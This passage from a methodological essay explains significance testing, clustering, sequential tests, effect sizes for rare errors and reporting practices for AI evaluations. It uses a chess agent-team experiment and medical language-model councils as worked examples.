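Small benchmarks often produce too few disagreements between two systems for a difference to be significant. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) applies McNemar's test to comparisons of AI agents. The test requires at least six disagreements in one direction, so the smallest gap that can be significant on *n* shared tasks is 6/*n*. With 48 software tasks from SWE-bench, that is 12.5 percentage points. Real agents disagree in both directions, and in simulations that allow for this, 80% power took a gap of 20.7 points. On AssistantBench, with 33 tasks, the minimum is 18.2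 points, but all the agents tested scored within 15.2 points of one another, so no pair could have differed significantly.

Shared openings are a fairly weak form of pairing in chess, since two games from one opening soon reach different positions. Le Mercier and colleagues' agents don't see earlier moves, so an experimenter could use a stronger design, giving both players the same few thousand positions and comparing their choices one by one. The positions could come from the lone agent's games, as long as the lone agent also chose its moves again. Otherwise its bad luck in the original games would count against it a second time.

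### When observations come in clusters

Related observations contain less information than the same number of independent ones. For clusters of *m* observations with a correlation of ρ within each cluster, the variance of the mean grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)·ρ.

If blunders in the same 20-move game had a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect would be 1.95, so the 4,700 moves per player needed to tell a 1% blunder rate from a 0.5% rate would become about 9,100, or 455 games.

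Accounting for related questions can greatly increase the standard error in tests of language models. Miller compared ordinary and clustered standard errors on results from Anthropic's models. The clustered error was three times as large as the ordinary one on DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, where the same questions appear in ten languages, and only 1.1 times as large on another reading test.

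Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how reusing templates affects the variation in scores on 100 mathematics problems, where each template generates problems with different names and numbers. Across repeated draws, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Confidence intervals that ignored the templates were equally wide in both cases, and in the second they contained the true score only 51% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

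The usual remedy is to resample whole clusters, but this requires enough clusters. With ten templates, the interval from Qiu's bootstrap contained the true score 85% of the time. When 40 programming tasks came from two software projects, the interval from a bootstrap over projects contained it 53% of the time. With only one project it never did, because there were no other projects to resample. Estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval accordingly restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for single-try scores. This worked less well for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries, where coverage fell to 76% in the most clustered design.

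Repeated runs of one case also form a cluster. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) tests software agents on 60 traps with three runs each, and its statistical power to compare two agents depends on the number of traps on which they differ, not on the 180 runs. Chatrath and colleagues require the bootstrap to resample the unit that the claim is about, so testing a claim about new games means resampling games.

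### Thresholds and comparisons chosen afterwards

Several cut-offs are reasonable for the chess data, and they lead to different p-values:

| Definition of a severe error | Lone agent | Team, first run | Fisher's test, by move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses at least 400 | 9 | 0 | 0.006 |
| Loses more than 200 | 16 | At most 3 | 0.02 or less |
| Worst-ranked candidate | 6 | 1 | 0.14 |

Each p-value is valid if moves are independent and the researcher fixed the definition before looking at the results. Someone who tries all three definitions and reports the smallest p-value will raise a false alarm more than 5% of the time. The risk is greatest with rare errors, because moving the cut-off slightly can add or remove one of a handful of events. The difference is in the same direction at cut-offs of 200 and 400, so the advantage in the first run doesn't depend entirely on the cut-off.

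Chatrath and colleagues require evaluators to fix the loss function, the share α that counts as the tail, and the acceptable risk before they see the final test results. If too few tail events occur for a precise estimate, the evaluator should report that the evidence is insufficient instead of relaxing the limit on acceptable risk.

Testing many systems causes a similar problem. In 20 comparisons between equally good systems, an average of one will be significant at the 5% level. Le Mercier and colleagues compared 13 set-ups with the team's first run. If none had really differed from that run and the tests had been independent, the chance of at least one significant result would have been 49%.

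The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0038. The lone agent's joint p-value of 0.009 would then not be significant. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results instead of the chance of any false alarm. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is no greater than 0.05·*i*/*m*, where *i* is its position in the list. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. Ten of the 13 comparisons had p-values below 0.001, so the lone agent's 0.009 comes eleventh and is significant because it is below 0.05·11/13, or about 0.042.

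Whether to correct a p-value for multiple comparisons depends on the purpose. The p-value for one model against a team can stand alone if that comparison was the main question from the start, but not if it is one interesting result among 13. Neither correction addresses the fact that all 13 comparisons used the same 20 games as their reference. If the team was lucky in those games, the luck affects every comparison.

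The comparison with the teammate report was one of four that Le Mercier and colleagues made between teams with and without such a report. In the other three, the mean loss changed by +11.0, −6.9 and +1.8 centipawns with the report, and all the intervals included zero. If there were no real effects, four independent comparisons would have a 19% chance of producing at least one 95% interval that excludes zero.

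*Skill Roulette* (2026), a study of how often coding agents use the skills available to them, leaves the individual p-values uncorrected. Instead, it reports for each hypothesis how many of up to 32 comparisons supported it and how many would be expected to by chance. It also uses *Boschloo's test*, a refinement of Fisher's test that detects more real differences while keeping the same limit on the rate of false alarms.

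### Advice on error bars for language models

Miller's article is the best-known guide to the statistics of language-model evaluations. It recommends a standard error with every score, clustered errors for related questions, paired comparisons and a power calculation. The number of questions needed to detect a difference δ between two models is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/*K*_A + σ_B²/*K*_B) / δ²,

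where ω² is the variance, from question to question, of the true difference between the models. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's score on a question varies from answer to answer, and *K*_A and *K*_B are the numbers of answers sampled per question. Extra answers shrink only the last two terms, so beyond a certain point only more questions help. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 percentage points to about 7.

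Miller also calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The calculation mistakenly uses ω² = 1/9 for the variance of the difference between two models' scores. The example assumes that these scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, so the variance should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, which gives 727 questions. The advice is still sensible, because the example also assumes that a model's score on a question doesn't vary from answer to answer, and such variation would increase the number of questions needed.

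These formulas rely on the *central limit theorem*, which states that the mean of many independent observations follows a nearly normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many specialised benchmarks have too few questions for this approximation. In simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true score too rarely. Fisher's test kept false alarms within the stated rate but was too conservative.

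For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either *Wilson's interval*, a better approximation for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. For comparisons they prefer Bayesian methods, which also give the probability that one system is better than the other. If the lone chess agent's blunders fell in four games, their uniform priors give a 97.6% probability that it blunders in a larger share of games than the team, while Fisher's p-value is 0.11. The 97.6% is less convincing than it sounds, because a uniform prior assumes that a player is as likely to have a blunder rate of 90% as one of 10%.

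The two papers disagree less than the second title suggests. Miller's formulas are meant for large numbers of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept them for benchmarks with thousands. But a benchmark large enough to estimate an average score can still be far too small to estimate the rate of rare errors, because the reliability of that estimate depends on the number of errors recorded. With 1,000 questions and a true error rate of 0.5%, the test will record just five errors on average, so the textbook 95% interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time.

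### Sequential tests for chess engines

An ordinary significance test is invalid if researchers look at the results and add more games when the p-value is not yet low enough, as those with few runs are often tempted to do. Checking five times at equal intervals and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.

A *sequential test* accounts for repeated checks of the data as results come in. In Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, the researcher specifies two hypotheses and keeps a running total. Each new result adds the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other. The test stops when the total reaches an upper or a lower limit. If both error rates are set at 5%, the limits are ±log(0.95/0.05), or ±2.94.

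Suppose a tester wants to know whether a system's error rate is 1% or 0.5%. Each error adds log(0.01/0.005) = 0.693 to a running total, and each clean trial subtracts 0.005. If no errors occur, the test stops after 585 trials in favour of the lower rate. On average, it takes about 1,700 trials if the rate is 0.5% and 1,400 if it is 1%, compared with about 3,100 for a fixed-size test with the same chances of reaching the wrong conclusion.

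Developers of chess engines use such tests constantly, because most changes to a strong engine affect its strength very little. Stockfish's developers typically need tens of thousands of games to measure these small Elo differences accurately. Volunteers' computers play the games on a system called Fishtest. A change usually has to pass a test with fast games and then another with slower ones.

The test compares two possible Elo differences. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists 0 against 2 points for improvements to Stockfish in fast games, and 0 against 10 for much weaker engines, whose developers can still find large gains. Code simplifications only need to avoid weakening the engine, so their bounds are −1.75 and 0.25. In an example from Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, developers removed a multiplier from the engine's evaluation, and the change passed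 after 38,008 fast games and 91,232 slow ones. At the chess team's pace of about 46 minutes per game, the fast games alone would take more than three years.

Fishtest also uses pairing. Two engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, and Fishtest scores the two games as a pair. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the model has five possible outcomes for a pair, from two losses to two wins, and needs considerably fewer games than a model of single games. If an opening strongly favours White, each engine will probably win once, and the model counts that as one even pair instead of two decisive games. In the fast test above, 54% of the pairs were even.

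Similar methods are spreading to other AI systems. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts Wald's test to check whether a new version of an AI agent has become worse, since each trial can cost up to a dollar. In robotics, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) develops a sequential test for comparing two control programs. It notes that Barnard's test, a powerful alternative to Fisher's, does not determine how many trials to run. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential tests from pass/fail results to graded scores, and its comparisons stopped on average well before their limit of 1,000 trials.

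Engine tests measure average results, so a rare blunder affects the result only through the points it loses. If a new system is clearly better on average, a sequential test may stop after a few dozen runs, long before an error that occurs once in 1,000 runs is likely to appear. An evaluator who also wants to compare severe errors needs a separate test for them, with its own hypotheses and many more runs.

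## Effect sizes for average quality and for rare errors

A p-value does not show how large a difference is, because it depends on the amount of data as well as on the difference itself. With tens of thousands of games, Stockfish's developers can detect a gain of two Elo points, which raises the expected score against the old version by only 0.3 percentage points. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives a formula that separates the two influences:

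*d* = *t* · √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂),

where *t* is the result of a t-test, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sample sizes, and *d* is the difference in means measured in standard deviations. A *t* of 2.5 gives a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02 whether each system has 20 observations or 2,000. But *d* is 0.79 in the first case and 0.08 in the second.

An *effect size* measures how large a difference is. The simplest is the difference in its natural units, which readers can compare with what matters to them. Le Mercier and colleagues consulted a chess expert and treated 100 centipawns, or one pawn, as the smallest important difference in final scores. The team's median lead over the lone agent was 198 centipawns in its first run, above that threshold, and 93 in its second, just below it.

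### Two systems with the same typical moves

In an invented example, an old and a new chess program each make 100 moves. Their ordinary moves are equally good, but the old program blunders four times and the new one once.

| Loss in centipawns | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 moves | 33 moves |
| 30 | 32 | 33 |
| 60 | 32 | 33 |
| 600 | 4 | 1 |

The mean losses are 52.8 and 35.7, a difference of 17.1. *Cohen's d* divides this by the pooled standard deviation *s*:

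*d* = (mean₁ − mean₂) / *s*, with *s*² = [(*n*₁ − 1)·*s*₁² + (*n*₂ − 1)·*s*₂²] / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2).

The standard deviations are 115 and 62, so *s* is 92 and *d* is 0.19. *d* tends to be slightly too large in small samples. *Hedges' g* corrects this by multiplying *d* by 1 − 3/(4(*n*₁ + *n*₂) − 9). The factor is 0.996 here and would be 0.958 with ten moves per program.

Cohen's widely used benchmarks for *d* are 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one. Lakens calls these values arbitrary and points out that an intervention with a *d* of 0.1 would be very valuable if it reliably reduced suicides.

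*Cliff's delta* ignores the size of the losses and only counts which program did worse in each possible pair of moves, one from each program:

δ = (pairs in which the old program lost more − pairs in which the new one did) / all pairs.

Of the 10,000 pairs, the old program lost more in 3,564, the new one lost more in 3,264, and the rest are ties, so δ = 0.03. The *probability of superiority* is the chance that the new program does better in a random pair, counting ties as half. It equals (1 + δ)/2, or 51.5%. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) lists the usual size bands for Cliff's delta, in which anything below 0.147 is negligible. The difference between these two programs therefore counts as negligible, even though one blunders four times as often as the other.

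### What a few extreme losses do to each measure

A second comparison has the same difference in means but no blunders. One program loses 0, 30 or 60 equally often, and the other loses 17.1 more on every move.

| Effect size | Fewer blunders | Better on every move |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Cohen's *d* | 0.19 | 0.7 |
| Probability of superiority | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Difference in the 90% quantile | 0 | 17.1 |
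| Difference in CVaR, worst tenth | 162 | 17.1 |
| Difference in blunder rate | 3 points | 0 |

Cohen's *d* is almost four times smaller in the first comparison because blunders raise the standard deviation much more than they raise the mean. The old program's other 96 moves have a standard deviation of about 25, and including the four blunders raises that to 115. Making the blunders worse hardly increases *d*. If each lost 6,000 centipawns instead of 600, the difference in means would grow from 17 to 179, but *d* would stay at 0.19.

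When standard deviations differ this much, Lakens recommends *Glass's delta*, which divides by the standard deviation of the comparison group alone. Glass's delta is 0.15 with the old program as the comparison group and 0.28 with the new one, so it depends heavily on the choice of comparison group. In the chess team's first run, the difference in mean final scores was 279 centipawns and the lone agent's standard deviation was 576, so Glass's delta is 0.48.

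Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, tested effect sizes on skewed data and found that Cohen's *d* accurately estimates the standardised difference in means. But this difference may not be what the evaluator cares about. They suggest also measuring how much the two distributions overlap, which can reveal differences in shape. In the example, however, the overlap is 97%, so this measure also misses the blunders.

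The difference in CVaR (the mean loss over the worst share of cases) does reflect rare errors. The old program's worst ten moves lost 276 on average, and the new program's lost 114. The 90% quantile is 60 for both programs despite this difference. As *Robust and Agnostic Learning of Conditional Distributional Treatment Effects* (2022) points out, a quantile is unaffected by how large the losses beyond it are.

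Researchers already use differences in CVaR to compare treatments and AI systems. *Detection of treatment effects by covariate-adjusted expected shortfall* (2010) proposes a test of this difference for clinical trials and shows that it can need far fewer patients than a test on means. This advantage presumably requires a treatment that acts mainly on the worst-off patients, and enough of those patients to average over. *SHARP* (2026) gave 901 prompts to 11 language models and compared the models' mean losses on their worst 5% of prompts, about 45 per model. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 44 of the 55 pairs of models. The intervals are for the difference because two models' separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for their difference excludes zero.

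### Differences and ratios of error rates

If the outcome is simply whether an error occurred, there are three common effect sizes. Let *p*₁ be the error rate of the new system and *p*₀ that of the old one:

- risk difference = *p*₁ − *p*₀
- risk ratio = *p*₁ / *p*₀
- odds ratio = [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)]

In the chess team's first run, 0.8% of moves lost more than 200 centipawns, compared with 4.0% for the lone agent. The risk difference is −3.2 percentage points, or one fewer such error about every 31 moves. The risk ratio is 0.20, an 80% reduction, and the odds ratio is 0.19.

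The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when errors are rare, but makes the effect look larger when errors are common. In the ophthalmology study by Misaghi and colleagues, the council of fast models gave harmful answers in 16% of cases and its average member in 31.75%. The risk ratio is 0.50 and the odds ratio is 0.41. A reader who mistakes the odds ratio for a risk ratio would think that the rate of harmful answers fell by 59% instead of 50%.

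The risk ratio has a different drawback, which is that it depends on whether one counts failures or successes. The flagship council raised the share of correct diagnoses from 90.75% to 95%, a relative increase of 5%. The same change reduced wrong diagnoses by 46%.

### The same councils on two scales

Whether teams help more with severe errors than with average quality can depend on which of the two scales is used. The table shows both scales for the medical councils. The last column gives the ratio when a second language model graded the same answers.

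| Council and outcome | Average member | Council | Difference | Ratio | Ratio, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship, wrong diagnosis | 9.25% | 5% | −4.25 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Flagship, harmful answer | 22.5% | 10% | −12.5 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Fast, wrong diagnosis | 13.5% | 4% | −9.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Fast, harmful answer | 31.75% | 16% | −15.75 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Open-weight, wrong diagnosis | 16.75% | 9% | −7.75 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
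| Open-weight, harmful answer | 38.5% | 22% | −16.5 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

In percentage points, harm fell more than misdiagnosis in all three councils. In relative terms, it fell more only in the flagship council, and the second judge's grades reverse that result. Harm fell more in points largely because harmful answers were more than twice as common as wrong diagnoses to begin with.

Most of these harms were not severe, so they are a poor proxy for rare, severe errors. With all three groups pooled, severely harmful answers fell from 4.7% for single models to 2.0% for the councils. Wrong diagnoses fell from 13.2% to 6.0%. The ratios are nearly the same (0.43 and 0.46), but the improvement in percentage points was much larger for diagnosis (7.2 against 2.7). The ratio for severe harm is also very uncertain, because the councils gave only six such answers. Even if all answers were independent, its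 95% interval would run from 0.19 to 0.99.

The chess results also depend on the scale. In the first run, the error rate fell by 3.2 points, but the share of moves on which the team failed to find the best candidate rose by 5.8 points, from 29.0% to 34.8%, when each game counts equally. In relative terms, the first fell by 80% and the second rose by 20%. Centipawns put both kinds of error on one scale, where avoiding nine blunders clearly outweighs some extra near-misses.

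The right scale depends on the question. A hospital deciding whether to pay for a council needs the difference, which shows how many patients the council would spare. The theory of voting predicts that a vote removes a larger share of errors when they are rarer, so a test of the theory should use ratios. Ratios may also carry over better to settings where errors are more or less common, but this is not guaranteed.

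Changing the scale of an effect size doesn't correct bias in the grades. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that significance tests on raw scores from a language-model judge produce too many false positives, even when the judge and people agree closely. To correct this, people can also grade a random sample of the answers, and their grades can be used to estimate the judge's bias. For example, if the judge finds harm in 10% of all answers and in 10% of the sample, but people find it in 14% of the sample, the corrected estimate for all answers is 14%. This correction would be especially useful for the severity of harm, on which the two medical judges often disagreed.

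### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

In a small study, only a large observed difference can be significant. With 20 chess games per player, the smallest significant difference by Fisher's test is five games with a blunder for one player and none for the other, or 25 percentage points. If a team truly reduces the share of games with a blunder from 30% to 15%, every significant result in its favour with samples this small will overstate the 15-point improvement by at least two thirds.

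*Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) illustrates this problem, often called the *winner's curse*, with a true *d* of 0.2 and 33 people per group. The observed *d* must be at least about 0.49 to reach significance, about two and a half times the true value.

Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, simulated trials with a true *d* of 0.5 and kept only the significant results:

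| Power | Average estimate divided by the true difference | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.13 | 0% |
| 50% | 1.41 | Under 0.1% |
| 30% | 1.78 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 2.86 | 5.5% |

Confidence intervals can mislead readers who see only significant results. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) proves that the relative exaggeration of effect sizes grows as power falls. It also shows that if power is below 50%, the 95% intervals of significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

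*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes how the exaggeration then undermines the next study. Researchers base their sample size on the inflated effect, recruit too few patients, and fail to replicate the first result. In chess, a researcher who believed the error rates of 4.0% and 0.8% would plan about 355 moves per player to have 80% power. If the team's true rate were 2%, the experiment would need about 1,140 moves per player, and 355 would give it only about 35% power.

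The chess team's second run looks like a failed replication of this kind. The share of moves that lost more than 200 centipawns rose from 0.8% to 5.3%, so the risk ratio against the lone agent rose from 0.20 to 1.3. The second run wasn't an exact repeat, because it added the report on teammates. But anyone who saw only the first run's results should have expected the true benefit to be smaller than the observed one.

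### Ratios when counts are near zero

The lone agent made nine blunders in 400 moves and the team none in the 314 moves of its first run, which gives a risk ratio of zero. One or two unlucky moves by the team would have changed the ratio considerably:

| Team's blunders | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.3 points | 0 |
| 1 | −1.9 points | 0.14 |
| 2 | −1.6 points | 0.28 |

The inverse ratio is even less stable. The lone agent blundered seven times as often as the team if the team blundered once, and 3.5 times as often if the team blundered twice. If the team never blundered, the ratio is infinite.

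Analysts often avoid zeros by adding half an event to each count. This gives a ratio of 0.07, but adding a tenth of an event gives 0.01, so the estimate depends more on the amount added than on the data. An exact 95% interval is more useful, and it runs from 0 to 0.65 if moves are independent. The first run is therefore compatible with a team that never blunders and with one that avoids only about a third of the lone agent's blunders.

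### What to report

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, offers software that writes a model sentence for comparing two language models. It states the difference in scores, its 95% interval, the p-value of a paired test and the number of questions. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends an order: the absolute effect, the relative effect, the interval, the conditions under which the result holds, and the test last. Both formats work for rare errors as well, but the report then needs a separate entry for them. For the chess experiment, it could contain the following:

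| Item | One agent against the team's first run |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one opponent rated 2200, the same 20 openings |
| Cost per move | 1 call against 12 |
| Data | 20 games each, with 400 and 314 moves |
| Average | Mean loss of 31.5 against 20.7, a difference of 10.8 |
| Typical decision | Best candidate on 71.0% against 69.1% of all moves |
| Rare errors (losses of 400 or more) | 9 against 0, risk ratio 0, interval 0 to 0.65 |
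| Spread of the errors | Number of games with at least one blunder |
| Test | Fisher's test by move, p = 0.006, and the same test by game |
| Repetition | Second run of the team, with a mean loss of 37.9 |

The raw counts are essential because readers can use them to compute any of the effect sizes above. Chatrath and colleagues ask that any report that includes CVaR give the number of observations that contribute to the tail, next to the estimate and its upper bound.

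Krishnamachari recommends the bootstrap as the default way to compute confidence intervals, but Arawjo warns against it for fewer than 100 cases, based on his simulations. Arawjo's advice seems safer for rare errors, because a bootstrap interval has zero width when no errors occur. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) handles this well. Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures in 40 scenarios, and a note to the table of bootstrap intervals gives an exact upper bound of 8.8% on its failure rate.

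A non-significant difference also doesn't establish that typical decisions stayed the same. Krachnamachari's method is to choose, before the experiment, the largest difference that would count as the same, and then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. The team found the best candidate 1.9 points less often than the lone agent over all moves. If moves were independent, the 95% interval would run from −8.7 to +4.9 points. This extends beyond a margin of 5 points, so with that margin the experiment could not establish that the team's typical move was as good as the lone agent's.
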